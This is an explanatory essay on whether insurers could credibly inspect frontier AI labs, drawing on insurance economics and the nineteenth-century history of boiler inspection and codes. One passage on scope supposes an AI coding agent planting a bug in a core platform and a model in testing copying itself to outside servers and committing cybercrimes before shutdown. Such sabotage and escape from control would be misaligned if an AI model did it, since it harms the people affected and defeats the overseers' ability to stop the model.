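# Could Insurance-Backed Inspection Provide Credible Oversight of Frontier AI Labs?

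## What would an insurer need in order to oversee an AI lab?

Insurance-backed inspection is a form of private oversight in which an insurer examines a dangerous activity before agreeing to cover it, attaches conditions, and keeps checking while the cover lasts. Several writers now propose this arrangement for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the simplest version, the law requires a lab to carry insurance against the harm it may do to others, and no insurer will sell that cover without sending inspectors. The price depends on what the inspectors find, so a lab with weak safeguards pays more, and one with very weak safeguards may not be able to buy cover at all.

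*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that insurers already work this way with boilers, buildings and cars. Boilers came first, and advocates usually have in mind Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company that both insured and inspected them. The idea has recently gained some political relevance. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who would pay. A month earlier, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) had proposed a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The labs would fund it, and it would enforce standards and review incidents.

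### How insurance works

An insurer promises to pay for a defined kind of loss in return for a premium, usually paid every year. *Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown, 2005), a study note for trainee actuaries, uses a small example to show why both sides can gain. A car owner has an 80% chance of getting through the year without an accident, a 10% chance of a loss of 500, an 8% chance of a loss of 5,000 and a 2% chance of losing the whole car, worth 15,000. The average loss is 0.10 × 500 + 0.08 × 5,000 + 0.02 × 15,000 = 750. Most owners could afford a loss of 750, but the actual loss can be much larger. The standard deviation, which measures how far results tend to stray from the average, is 2,442, or 3.26 times the average.

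If one insurer covers 100 such owners, the expected losses total 75,000. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of owners, to about 24,400, which is 0.326 times the expected total. In general, for *n* independent policyholders with average loss μ and standard deviation σ, this ratio is σ/(μ√*n*), which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The insurer can therefore replace each owner's unpredictable loss with a fixed premium of 975 (750 plus, say, 30% for expenses and bad years) and be fairly confident of staying solvent.

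Two clauses in the contract leave part of the loss with the owner. A deductible is the amount of each loss that the owner bears before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of 500, the chance of a claim in the example falls from 20% to 10%, and the insurer's expected cost falls from 750 to 650 per policy. A policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Adding a limit of 12,500 lowers the expected cost further, to 610, and an owner whose car is a total loss then bears 2,500 of the 15,000. Insurers similarly limit their own exposure by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In one common form, the insurer pays claims up to an agreed amount and the reinsurer pays the rest.

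This arithmetic assumes that the owners' accidents are independent. If the hundred owners always had the same accident in the same year, the ratio would stay at 3.26 and pooling would achieve nothing. This is one reason it is uncertain how much of an AI catastrophe anyone can insure.

The insurer also has to know whom it is insuring so that it can underwrite, which means deciding whether to take on a customer, on what conditions and at what price. Suppose that half of the hundred owners are careful drivers who each expect to lose 400 a year, and the other half are reckless and expect to lose 1,100. The average is still 750, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone 975. Some careful drivers leave because that is far more than they expect to lose. If only the reckless remain, the insurer collects 975 from each for risks that cost it 1,100. This is adverse selection, the tendency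 of the riskiest customers to be the most eager buyers. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, thinks that a complete collapse of the pool is unlikely in practice, but the threat of losing good customers gives insurers a strong reason to distinguish them from risky ones. They would have a lot to learn about a frontier lab, because its staff know far more about the weak points of their models than any outsider does.

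Moral hazard is the other classic difficulty. A customer who no longer bears the loss has less reason to prevent it, and a higher policy limit weakens that reason further. As Anderson and Brown point out, a private insurance industry does not in itself reduce how often losses occur or how large they are, so any gain in safety has to come from something the insurer does besides pooling risk.

Insurers do have motives to do more. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every accident it prevents. Reducing risk also lets it charge lower premiums, which attract customers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that very uneven losses force an insurer to hold more capital in reserve, so steadier losses are worth paying for. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so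 has a commercial stake in the idea, although the company did not fund this research.) Scholars disagree about how often these motives outweigh moral hazard.

### Liability, and firms that cannot pay

The car owners insured their own property, but a frontier lab would mostly need liability insurance, which covers what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. Such a policy has value only where the law already makes the lab pay for that harm.

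The two most important liability rules are negligence, which requires the victim to show that the injurer was careless, and strict liability, which makes the injurer pay for the harm it caused whether or not it took care. If criminals used a lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to prove under negligence that the lab's safeguards fell short of reasonable care. This is hard when there is little agreement on what reasonable care means for such a product. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but the hospital would still have to show that the law treats the lab as a cause of the harm.

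The liability rule also affects how an insurer tries to reduce its losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, stresses that a liability insurer loses money when its customer is held liable, which does not happen every time someone is hurt. The insurer can cut its losses by making the customer safer or by helping the customer avoid blame, for instance by keeping damaging records out of court. Under strict liability, the customer is liable whether or not it was careless, so the insurer gains less from hiding evidence of carelessness and prevention becomes the better investment. Trout therefore favours strict and clearly assigned liability for AI catastrophes.

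The liability rule also determines which insurer has a reason to inspect. Omri Ben-Shahar and Logue make this point about ordinary products in a research summary published by the Cato Institute. If manufacturers aren't liable for injuries, the victims' own health and life insurers pay, and those insurers don't know which products their customers use. Under strict liability, the manufacturers' insurers pay, and they already ask how each company designs, tests and builds what it sells.

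A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so liability alone gives it too little reason to take precautions. Suppose a lab has assets of $2 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the lab can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. A precaution that would remove the risk for $50 million a year is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the lab. Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion could make it worthwhile for the lab too. The premium would have to be at least $100 million a year without the precaution, but could fall almost to nothing with it, provided that the insurer can tell whether the lab has taken it.

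The example also shows why the cover would have to be compulsory. A judgment-proof firm gains little from insuring against bills it would never pay, and Logue concludes that insurance works badly as a regulator of such firms unless the law requires them to buy it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a mandate for AI developers, partly for this reason. The argument is weaker for the largest developers. Trout notes in a later article that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so only an enormous disaster would exhaust them, while a smaller developer could fail after much smaller losses.

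### What an insurer can do to a policyholder

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the article on which the Cato Institute's version is based, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers sometimes regulate conduct better than governments because insurers collect more information about risk and lose money when they misjudge it. Deductibles and coverage limits already leave policyholders with some of the loss. The table lists insurers' other tools, with examples from Ben-Shahar and Logue and from Trout.

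| Tool | What the insurer does | Example from another trade |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Charges careful customers less | Car insurers often take 20% off for a device that tracks stolen cars |
| Conditions of cover | Sells only to customers who adopt certain safeguards | Cyber insurers require more than a password to log in |
| Inspection | Sends its own experts to look | Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built |
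| Advice | Teaches customers to avoid losses | Insurers of workplace injuries coach employers on layout and training |
| Refusal to insure | Turns the customer away | Without home insurance most Americans cannot get a mortgage |
| Refusal to pay | Rejects a claim if the customer lied or broke the terms | Insurers check an application closely once a claim arrives, and cancel the policy if they find a material falsehood |
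| Safety research | Pays for tests and better designs | American car insurers run an institute that crash-tests cars |
| Lobbying | Presses the government for stricter rules | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags |

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes how liability insurers use such tools against both adverse selection and moral hazard. Inspection helps an insurer tell good customers from bad before the sale and see whether a customer has grown careless afterward. It also makes the other tools more precise, because an insurer that has not looked inside a lab can base its price only on rough signs of risk, such as the lab's size or number of users.

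Even so, Logue finds that insurers do surprisingly little direct regulation, meaning telling a customer which specific steps to take. This is partly because information about each customer is expensive to collect. Liability may also deter them. In most American states, an insurer that carries out a safety inspection owes reasonable care to anyone who relies on it, and victims can sue if the inspection was careless. Officials at several large insurers told Logue that this made them reluctant to get too involved, though he could not check the claim without data that insurers rarely share. Competing insurers also tend to leave safety research and lobbying to one another, because the work benefits every insurer in the market, including those that paid nothing. In a 2024 paper, Trout expects this to matter less for AI catastrophes, because insurers would almost certainly have to pool their capacity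 to offer any cover at all.

An insurer also lacks the powers of a state. It can raise the premium, cancel the policy or refuse a claim, but it cannot fine anyone or compel a company by force.

### Five conditions of credible oversight

Oversight of a lab is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe that the overseer would notice a serious danger and get the lab to deal with it. According to Logue, any effective regulator needs a great deal of information about the conduct it regulates and a motive to act on that information in the public interest. For an insurer overseeing a frontier lab, these two requirements divide into five more specific conditions.

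First, the inspector would need access to what matters, which for a lab could include the results of internal safety tests, incident records, the security around the model, and models that the lab uses or tests but has not released. An inspector who sees only the finished product would miss anything that goes wrong earlier.

Access is of little use unless inspectors are competent to judge what they see. Even with a full set of test results, they must be able to tell whether the tests were any good and whether the lab's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker or unexpected behaviour by the model.

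An insurer's leverage, or power to make the lab change, depends on how badly the lab needs the policy. A higher premium matters little to a company that spends billions on computing, and a lab that may lawfully operate without insurance has little reason to fear cancellation. But if the law or the lab's customers require insurance, cancellation could stop the business.

Independence means that the inspector has a reason to report bad news. An insurer starts with an advantage over a consultant whom the lab pays for an opinion. The economist Victor Goldberg, whom Logue quotes, wrote that selling insurance and inspection together makes "the inspector's compensation contingent upon its success". But the insurer also wants to keep its customer, and a harsh report may send that customer to a rival. The advantage nearly vanishes with a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures. Trout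 says that Google and Microsoft already use captives, and judges that such insurers lack the independence to be a real check on the industry.

Finally, scope requires that the insurance cover the harms that matter. The smallest include a chatbot giving a customer faulty advice or a model reproducing copyrighted text. AI Frontiers describes more serious harms alleged in lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, which accused chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide. Trout's 2025 article describes hypothetical losses above $100 million. In one, a coding agent plants a bug in a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. In another, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down. Many people could die if a model helped terrorists make a biological weapon. The most extreme harm is a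 lasting loss of human control over AI systems.

Insurance does not restrain terrorists, because nobody can buy cover for an attack they intend to commit. It could influence a lab whose poor safeguards made the attack possible, if the law holds the lab liable and the policy covers that liability. No commercial policy could cover human extinction. Trout responds that measures against smaller catastrophes should also lower the risk of the largest ones, which is plausible only to the extent that they share causes. An insurer that excludes biological attacks loses nothing when one happens, so it has no financial reason to check whether the lab's model would help someone carry one out.

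## How did boiler insurers make inspection their business?

Boiler inspection began as a subscription service, and insurance came a few years later. In 1854 a disastrous explosion prompted public meetings in Manchester on preventing another. The engineer Sir William Fairbairn proposed that steam users jointly pay for expert inspectors. According to a biography of Fairbairn on the bookseller Alibris's website, the organisers enrolled 271 steam users before a further meeting in January 1855. Their society, best known by its later name, the Manchester Steam Users' Association, employed mechanical engineers to inspect members' boilers. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* lists cotton manufacturers among the members. At first the association paid nothing to members whose boilers exploded.

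Fitch suggests that this gap may have prompted the first boiler insurer, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries marking fifty years of boiler insurance in America. The Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in 1859 and added insurance to the inspections. It also took over some of the association's expertise. Its chief engineer, Robert Longridge, had held the same post at the Manchester association until 1858, according to Grace's Guide's *Steam Boiler Assurance Co*.

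Hartford Steam Boiler, now called HSB, traces the American version of the idea to the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group that several young businessmen formed in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1857. They reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and guarantee that the inspector had done the job properly. The company dates from June 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. For its first seventeen years it had no American competitor.

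### Why an inspector can see an explosion coming

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. In a cylindrical boiler of diameter *D* with plates of thickness *t*, steam at pressure *p* puts a stress of roughly *pD*/2*t* on the plates. For a boiler 60 inches across, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick, working at 80 pounds per square inch, the stress is 80 × 60 / (2 × 0.375) = 6,400 pounds per square inch. If corrosion eats away half the thickness of the plate, the stress doubles to 12,800 at the same pressure.

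Heat can weaken a plate too. Boiling water leaves behind a crust of minerals, called scale, that keeps the fire's heat from passing into the water, so the metal underneath overheats and softens. Low water overheats the plate faster, because it leaves hot metal with no water behind it. The last defence is the safety valve, which should open and let steam out when the pressure passes a set point. It won't open at that point if somebody has hung extra weight on its lever or if it has rusted shut.

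Most of these faults take time to develop and leave marks that a trained person can find. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed Hartford's report for February 1869, which covers 332 boilers. Inspectors found 226 defects and judged 26 dangerous. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broke a hole through it. Three safety valves did not work at all.

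The same report criticized official inspections. State and city laws at the time required only a hydraulic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. This test can show that a boiler withstood the pressure that day, but not how much sound metal is left. Hartford said it had found many badly corroded boilers in places where the law required a test every year.

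By 1915 the company was recording defects on a very different scale. The table gives a selection of its figures for that year, which Fitch reproduces from *The Locomotive*, Hartford's own magazine.

| Defect | Cases found in 1915 | Judged dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the plates | 42,673 | 1,557 | 4% |
| Sediment or loose scale | 26,808 | 1,963 | 7% |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 | 5% |
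| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 | 44% |
| Defective pressure gauges | 7,958 | 1,050 | 13% |
| Overloaded safety valves | 1,489 | 453 | 30% |
| Low water | 412 | 118 | 29% |
| No pressure gauge at all | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| All defects, including those not listed | 178,992 | 22,077 | 12% |

From 1906 to 1915 the company's inspectors found 1,685,920 defects and judged 184,240 of them, or about 11%, to be dangerous. Both figures come from the company, which had an interest in showing customers how much it found. Not every dangerous defect ends in an explosion, either. Fitch claims only that the discoveries had "probably" prevented some very disastrous explosions, which seems a fair reading of the figures.

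### From application to cancellation

A. D. Risteen, who worked for Hartford, explained its methods in a chapter that Zartman (1909) reprinted in *Yale Readings in Insurance*. When an owner applied for cover, the company sent an inspector, much as a life insurer sends a new customer to a doctor. After the owner let the boiler cool, the inspector crawled inside if there was room, measured the plates and the spacing of the rivets, and answered up to seventy-five questions on a printed form. A chief inspector used these measurements to calculate the highest safe pressure, and sometimes found a weakness that the inspector had missed.

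If a boiler needed repairs, the company would not insure it until the owner had made them and an inspector had returned to check the work. If it was past repair, the inspector condemned it. Fire insurers often accepted worse risks for higher premiums, but Hartford refused to. When there was reason to doubt a boiler's safety, Risteen wrote, there was "no rate at which a boiler is insurable".

Once the policy began, inspectors usually came four times a year, and the company reserved the right to enter at any other time. The owner knew about one of the four visits in advance and emptied the boiler for a full examination. Inspectors made the other visits without warning, while the boiler was running, to see how the staff normally treated it. They checked whether the safety valve moved freely, whether there was enough water, and whether the pressure was within the limit set in the policy.

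On one of these surprise visits, to a cotton mill in Massachusetts, the inspector found nobody in the boiler room and heard steam escaping. The inspector drew the fire from under the boiler and disconnected it from the other boilers. Once it had cooled, it was clear that a brick arch had fallen and let the hot gases strike a part of the boiler that had no water behind it. The metal there had bulged and torn loose from its rivets. Risteen thought the boiler would probably have burst within minutes.

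Visits like this also addressed a problem that Risteen left out. Risteen called moral hazard negligible in boiler insurance because hardly anyone would blow up a boiler on purpose to collect the money. That argument covers only fraud. An insured owner could still put off repairs or hire a cheaper attendant, and an inspector who might arrive on any day had some chance of catching either.

The company's response to a defect depended on how serious it was. If the defect was trivial, the company asked the owner in a written report to watch it. If it was close to dangerous, the owner had to repair it soon, and the inspector returned to check. If it was immediately dangerous, the company told the owner not to use the boiler until it was safe.

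Hartford could not enforce any of this directly, but it could cancel the policy and return part of the premium. According to Risteen, few owners would risk that, because if the boiler later exploded they would have no insurance and would face heavy lawsuits for ignoring expert advice. The company's leverage therefore came partly from liability law. Risteen, a company employee, had reason to present the system favorably and does not say how many owners refused to comply.

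The inspectors had little reason to be lenient, because they earned the same whether a boiler passed or failed. But Hartford lost a premium with every boiler it turned away, and Risteen says boiler insurers did not like to condemn boilers wholesale. Hartford still condemned 572 in 1908 alone, and 19,700 between its founding and the end of that year. In most cases the owner had not known of the danger. It probably helped that until 1883 an American owner who disliked the verdict could go without insurance but could not take the boiler to a more lenient insurer.

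Inspecting so many boilers made the inspectors better at their work. A factory's own attendant might have long experience but knew only a few boilers, whereas an inspector had seen hundreds or thousands and had followed many of them from year to year. In England, Longridge turned the same kind of experience into published reports. According to Elton Engineering Books, the early reports mostly described common defects found in Longridge's own inspections. Later ones examined particular explosions and their likely causes, and some included plates of mangled boilers.

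Hartford learned from boiler failures in a similar way. After an explosion, its adjuster worked out how much to pay and searched the wreckage for the cause. It also ran a chemical laboratory that analysed customers' water when it caused trouble, and a design department that drew up plans for new boilers, usually for free. Hartford's specifications became widely used standards, an early step towards the engineering codes.

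Boiler insurers could learn from inspections because they made so many. In 1908 Hartford's more than 200 inspectors made 124,990 complete internal and external inspections of machines that broke in much the same ways year after year. An insurer of frontier labs would have only a handful of customers, whose products would change between inspections.

### What the premium paid for

Hartford's founders had very little data when they set their first prices. Fitch believes they borrowed a little from the short experience of the English companies and otherwise relied on judgement. They charged 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured per year, with a minimum of $30. A plant owner might insure each of two boilers for $750 and the machinery and buildings for $2,500, for a total of $4,000. At a pressure of 80 pounds, the owner paid 1%, or $40 a year. The rate rose with pressure, up to 1.5%, or $60. Risteen adds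 that boilers that had been in service for some years cost more to insure than new ones.

From the early 1880s, boiler pressure affected the price much less, and rates fell. By 1909 Hartford charged most customers 1% of the insured amount for a three-year policy. Insuring a single boiler for $5,000 therefore cost $50, or $16.67 a year.

Risteen says that explosion losses took about 10% of Hartford's premiums, profit took another 10%, and the remaining 80% paid for finding customers and inspecting their boilers. Fitch, writing about the trade in general, estimates that inspection alone took about half of premium income.

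Risteen's figures give some idea of how rare the company expected explosions to be. The owner paid one three-hundredth of the sum insured each year, but only a tenth of that went towards losses, which would pay for one total loss in every 3,000 years of cover. Risteen compares the price to an even bet that an inspected boiler would not blow up in 300 years, which treats the whole premium as if it went towards losses. Measured by expected payouts alone, the policy was poor value, since the owner of the $5,000 boiler paid $50 and could expect about $5 back. Most of the rest paid for experts to look after the boiler and for selling the policy.

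Fitch thought this was right, because a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being compensated for one. He also warned that an insurer that skimped on inspection risked a disproportionate rise in claims. He gave no figures for this, but insurers' spending suggests they believed it.

The old percentage rates suited policies that put a fixed sum on each boiler. They worked badly once insurers began to sell "blanket" policies, in which one sum covered everything an explosion might damage, and the trade finally dropped them in 1913. Fitch offers a formula as possibly the best method so far for calculating a basic premium. With *c* for the flat charge per boiler, it is

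premium = (*cN* + *L*) + (2*M* + 0.10*MN*)

where *N* is the number of boilers and *M* is the amount of cover in thousands of dollars.

The first bracket covers inspection and running costs. Each boiler adds the flat charge *c*, which also includes an allowance for agents' commission and office expenses. *L* adjusts for the district, because inspectors in the South and West spent more time and money travelling between boilers than those in the crowded North. The second bracket covers losses. The owner pays $2 per thousand dollars of cover, however many boilers there are, and another ten cents per thousand for each boiler, since a plant with more boilers is somewhat more likely to have an accident.

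Suppose a plant with three boilers buys $60,000 of cover. The charge for losses is 2 × 60 + 0.10 × 60 × 3 = $138. If *c* were $30, an illustrative figure, and the district added nothing, inspection and expenses would come to $90 and the whole premium to $228. With only $15,000 of cover, the charge for losses would fall to $34.50 while the $90 stayed the same, so most of the premium on a small policy paid for inspection and expenses.

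The formula also corrected an odd result of the old system. Factories were replacing groups of small boilers with single large ones. When insurers allowed a standard sum for each boiler, an owner who replaced three with one paid only a third as much, although Fitch thought the danger had probably increased. Under the formula, an owner who made the same change and kept $60,000 of cover would still pay $126 towards losses.

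Fitch knew that risk also varied by trade. Iron and steel works had above-average losses, and so did power companies and street railways, perhaps because the load on their boilers rose and fell so sharply. Sawmills had more explosions than the power companies and railways, and Fitch blamed this partly on poor care. Boilers used only for heating cost insurers much less than those that drove machinery. Water-tube boilers, in which water runs through tubes surrounded by hot gas, cost more per boiler to inspect than other types.

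None of this appears in the formula, though insurers could presumably adjust the basic premium it produced. The formula also has no term for how well an owner maintained the boiler, so it gave careful owners no discount, but careless owners could lose their policies. Charging frontier labs more for weak safeguards would be closer to fire insurance than to what Hartford did.

Most railway locomotive boilers were uninsured and so remained outside the insurers' inspection system, despite extremely heavy losses. Fitch reports that locomotive explosions fell noticeably in the year or two before he wrote, and attributes this to federal rules on how railways built and inspected the boilers.

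### Small limits and large explosions

A few bad losses could easily bankrupt a new insurer with untested prices, but Hartford's early policies were too small for one explosion to do so. In early 1869 it had about 2,500 boilers under its care. If all of them had belonged to two-boiler plants like the one in Fitch's example, the company would have collected at least $50,000 a year, and no single explosion could have cost it more than $4,000. Explosions in different places were also largely independent, since corrosion in one mill did not affect the boilers in the next town. Pooling therefore worked as it does for car owners, and the company could survive some pricing mistakes while its founders learned.

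The limits did much less for customers and victims. The early policies covered only set amounts on boilers, machinery and buildings. Later ones also covered deaths, injuries and damage to neighbours' property, which mattered because a bursting boiler could fly half a mile. Even then, Hartford usually paid no more than $5,000 for any one death. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 per boiler a proper average for total cover. When three boilers exploded in Milwaukee in 1909, the loss was about $125,000, and a policy at that average would have paid $15,000 of it. The 1905 explosion at Brockton, Massachusetts, had destroyed about twice as much property. At Shamokin, Pennsylvania, thirty-six boilers exploded at once in 1894.

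Policy limits rose as the insurers grew richer, boilers grew larger and new laws made employers pay more for injuries at work. By the time of Fitch's paper, policies for several hundred thousand dollars were no longer unusual, and insurers increasingly reinsured part of the risk. Fitch warned that a disaster under one of these policies could cause greater losses, relative to premiums, than the trade had ever seen.

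Fitch did not think anyone could calculate this danger. He thought past explosions were no better a guide to the time and cost of the next great one than past earthquakes are to the next earthquake. The formula's ten cents per boiler was partly meant to provide for catastrophes, but Fitch did not claim it was enough. His advice was to "provide the best possible inspection service as a safeguard against it".

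This was reasonable advice for boilers, because large explosions had much the same causes as small ones and inspectors could look for those causes. Insurers could also afford to follow it, because the policy limit capped their losses even when nobody could say how likely a loss was. An insurer of frontier labs could begin the same way, with a few million dollars of cover, and raise its limits as it learned. While the limits stayed that low, most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall outside the policy. The insurer would lose the same few million in a disaster that killed thousands as in a much smaller accident that used up the limit, so it would have no greater financial reason to prevent the disaster.

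## How did boiler inspection lead to codes and laws, and did it prevent explosions?

An inspector could find rust or a stuck valve in a working boiler, but some dangers came from how the maker had built it. Hartford tried to reduce these dangers with specifications for materials and design. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the "Hartford Standards" to 1888. A year later the American Boiler Manufacturers Association, a new trade body, adopted them as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications.

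It is less clear how much the later standards owed to Hartford. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, tells the association's history without mentioning Hartford. He says the makers began with a standard for materials and in 1898 adopted a fuller specification, based on eight years of their own reports and discussions. Meier made boilers and had reason to credit the makers, just as HSB has reason to say that its standards quickly became the specifications for the trade. Both accounts could be true if the makers started from Hartford's text and then revised it.

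The standard bound only makers who chose to follow it. The association campaigned for state inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, and failed every time. Legislators thought such laws would be too hard on the makers and buyers of portable boilers for farms and oil wells. Meier wrote that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently." By his count, 1,985 boilers exploded in country districts between 1886 and 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the towns used far more steam power.

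### Brockton

On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It brought down part of the building, where about 200 people were working, and the wreckage caught fire. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

According to Hartford's own account, *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the company had inspected and insured this boiler since it was built in 1891. An inspector examined it in the maker's shop that year and tested it with water at 150 pounds per square inch. Another inspector went inside it on December 28, 1904, found no defects and pronounced it safe. The factory then left it idle until March 19, and it exploded the next morning.

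The cause appears to have been a crack in a lap joint, which a boilermaker forms by bending a plate into a cylinder, overlapping its edges and riveting them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the metal beside it flexes as pressure and temperature change. A crack can start where the overlapping edges touch and run deep into the metal, hidden from both inside and outside the boiler until it breaks through. In a butt joint, the alternative, the edges meet without overlapping and the boilermaker rivets straps across them.

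Investigators ruled out low water because a plug designed to melt when the water fell too far was still intact. At the inquest, two state inspectors and three insurers' inspectors agreed that no known test could reveal a crack of this kind. The insurers' inspectors had an obvious interest in that conclusion, more than the state inspectors did. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and laid the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler.

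Hartford already knew about the danger from an 1897 explosion in Rochester, New York, which was caused by a hidden seam crack and killed one of the company's inspectors. Hartford told American Machinist at the time that it had written about the weak point in construction and sent printed information to boiler makers across the country. It still went on insuring lap-joint boilers. Refusing them all would presumably have meant giving up a large part of its business, and the customers it refused could still have run their boilers.

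Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast commenting on a reposted copy of Hartford's article, disputes that the joint was to blame. He argues that the real fault was the old practice of punching rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal and made it crack. Even if he is right, a ban on large lap joints was a workable rule, because inspectors could easily see whether an assembled joint was a lap or a butt but could not tell how the maker had finished the holes.

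### The Massachusetts rules and the national code

The Massachusetts District Police had a boiler inspection department by 1895, and state law already required the melting plug. But the state lacked a full set of rules for building boilers and setting their pressure.

A second shoe-factory explosion, at Lynn in December 1906, added to the pressure for a law. Austin (2012), in *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*, notes that this boiler burst before seven in the morning, when production had not yet started. An hour or so later, it could have killed hundreds. The governor demanded prompt action in his address the next month. One proposal, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907), would have made insurers report every inspection to the chief of the District Police.

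Massachusetts set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules. Histories from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) give different dates for the resulting law. One gives 1909, while *140 Years and Counting* says the board published its boiler laws in 1908. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908), held in the state's archives, supports the earlier date. The rules covered rivets and safety plugs, and limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

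Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, and boiler makers that sold across state lines now faced the prospect of different rules in every state. That year Meier, by then ASME's president, proposed a common code, and ASME appointed a committee under John A. Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board. Brennan names eight members: Stevens, two professors, two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, a mechanical engineer and William H. Boehm, an insurance engineer. Insurers therefore had a say on the committee but were far from controlling it.

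Some boiler makers objected to limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. In 1914 John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, protested against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition of ASME's boiler code, which ran to 114 pages, is dated 1914 but was published in 1915. According to ASME, parts of its much longer successor are now law in 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province.

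Hartford also helped write the code. Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014) calls the company an original contributor. It was the only insurance or inspection company among the four organizations that ASME honored for the code's centenary.

### How an insurer's inspector came to work for the state

Even after a common code existed, each state with a boiler law could still demand its own stamp on the metal, and Brennan quotes an official who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps. In December 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl O. Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. According to the National Board, Myers summed up its aims in 1921 as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Its members were state officials, who wanted the same examination for inspectors everywhere. An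 inspector who passed could receive a commission, a licence that other states recognize. By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

The examination gave states a reason to trust inspectors they did not employ. Insurers already had trained people visiting boilers, so a state that accepted their findings saved money and spared the owner a second inspection. Under a bill from the Maine Legislature, an insurer's employee could become a "special inspector" by passing the state's examination or holding a National Board commission. The state paid no salary or expenses, and the inspector kept the authority only while working for that insurer.

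In Massachusetts today, a board writes the boiler rules or adopts those of a recognized engineering organization. Under Massachusetts Legislature's *Board of boiler rules*, a state inspector chairs the board, and its other four members are an operating engineer and one representative each of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers. Either the state or an authorized insurer's inspector then examines the boiler, as Massachusetts Legislature's *Persons authorized to inspect boilers* provides. If the boiler meets the rules and seems safe, the insurer reports this to the state, which issues a certificate stating the highest pressure allowed.

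Until May 2012 the insurer issued that certificate itself. The state then began issuing it and charging $50, while insurers continued to do the inspections, according to *MA adds step to boiler inspection*, a notice from the insurance agency DeLand Gibson.

In Hartford's early years, owners whose insurer dropped them could often keep running the boiler. Now, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Reports as to boilers not inspected by insurers*, an owner must tell the state immediately if an insurer stops inspecting for any reason, and the state can forbid the boiler's use.

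These laws require inspection, and insurance is only one way to get it. The Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Inspection Company List* (2026), for instance, lists both insurers and independent inspectors who work for a fee. Unlike an insurer, a fee inspector has no claim to pay if the boiler explodes. Insurers compete by bundling inspection with their cover. FM tells customers in *Jurisdictional inspections* that its cover includes an inspection, which replaces the one they would otherwise buy from the authorities. Proposals to license private verifiers of AI would divide the work between state and inspector in a similar way.

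### Did explosions become rarer?

National counts of explosions show no obvious fall after insurers arrived. HSB says that in the 1850s a boiler exploded almost every four days, or about 90 times a year. Hartford's records for 1880, reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and puts the ten-year average at about the same. Meier's figures for 1886 to 1896 average about 195 a year.

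But there were many more boilers by then, and they ran at higher pressures. ASME puts typical pressure at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890. In a boiler of the same width and thickness, that change multiplies the stress on the plates by 2.7. The risk per boiler may well have fallen while the total number of explosions rose, but without a count of boilers in the 1850s nobody can calculate by how much. Record-keeping may also have improved. *Steam* assumes that many explosions still went unrecorded in the 1880s, and the share missed in the 1850s could have been larger.

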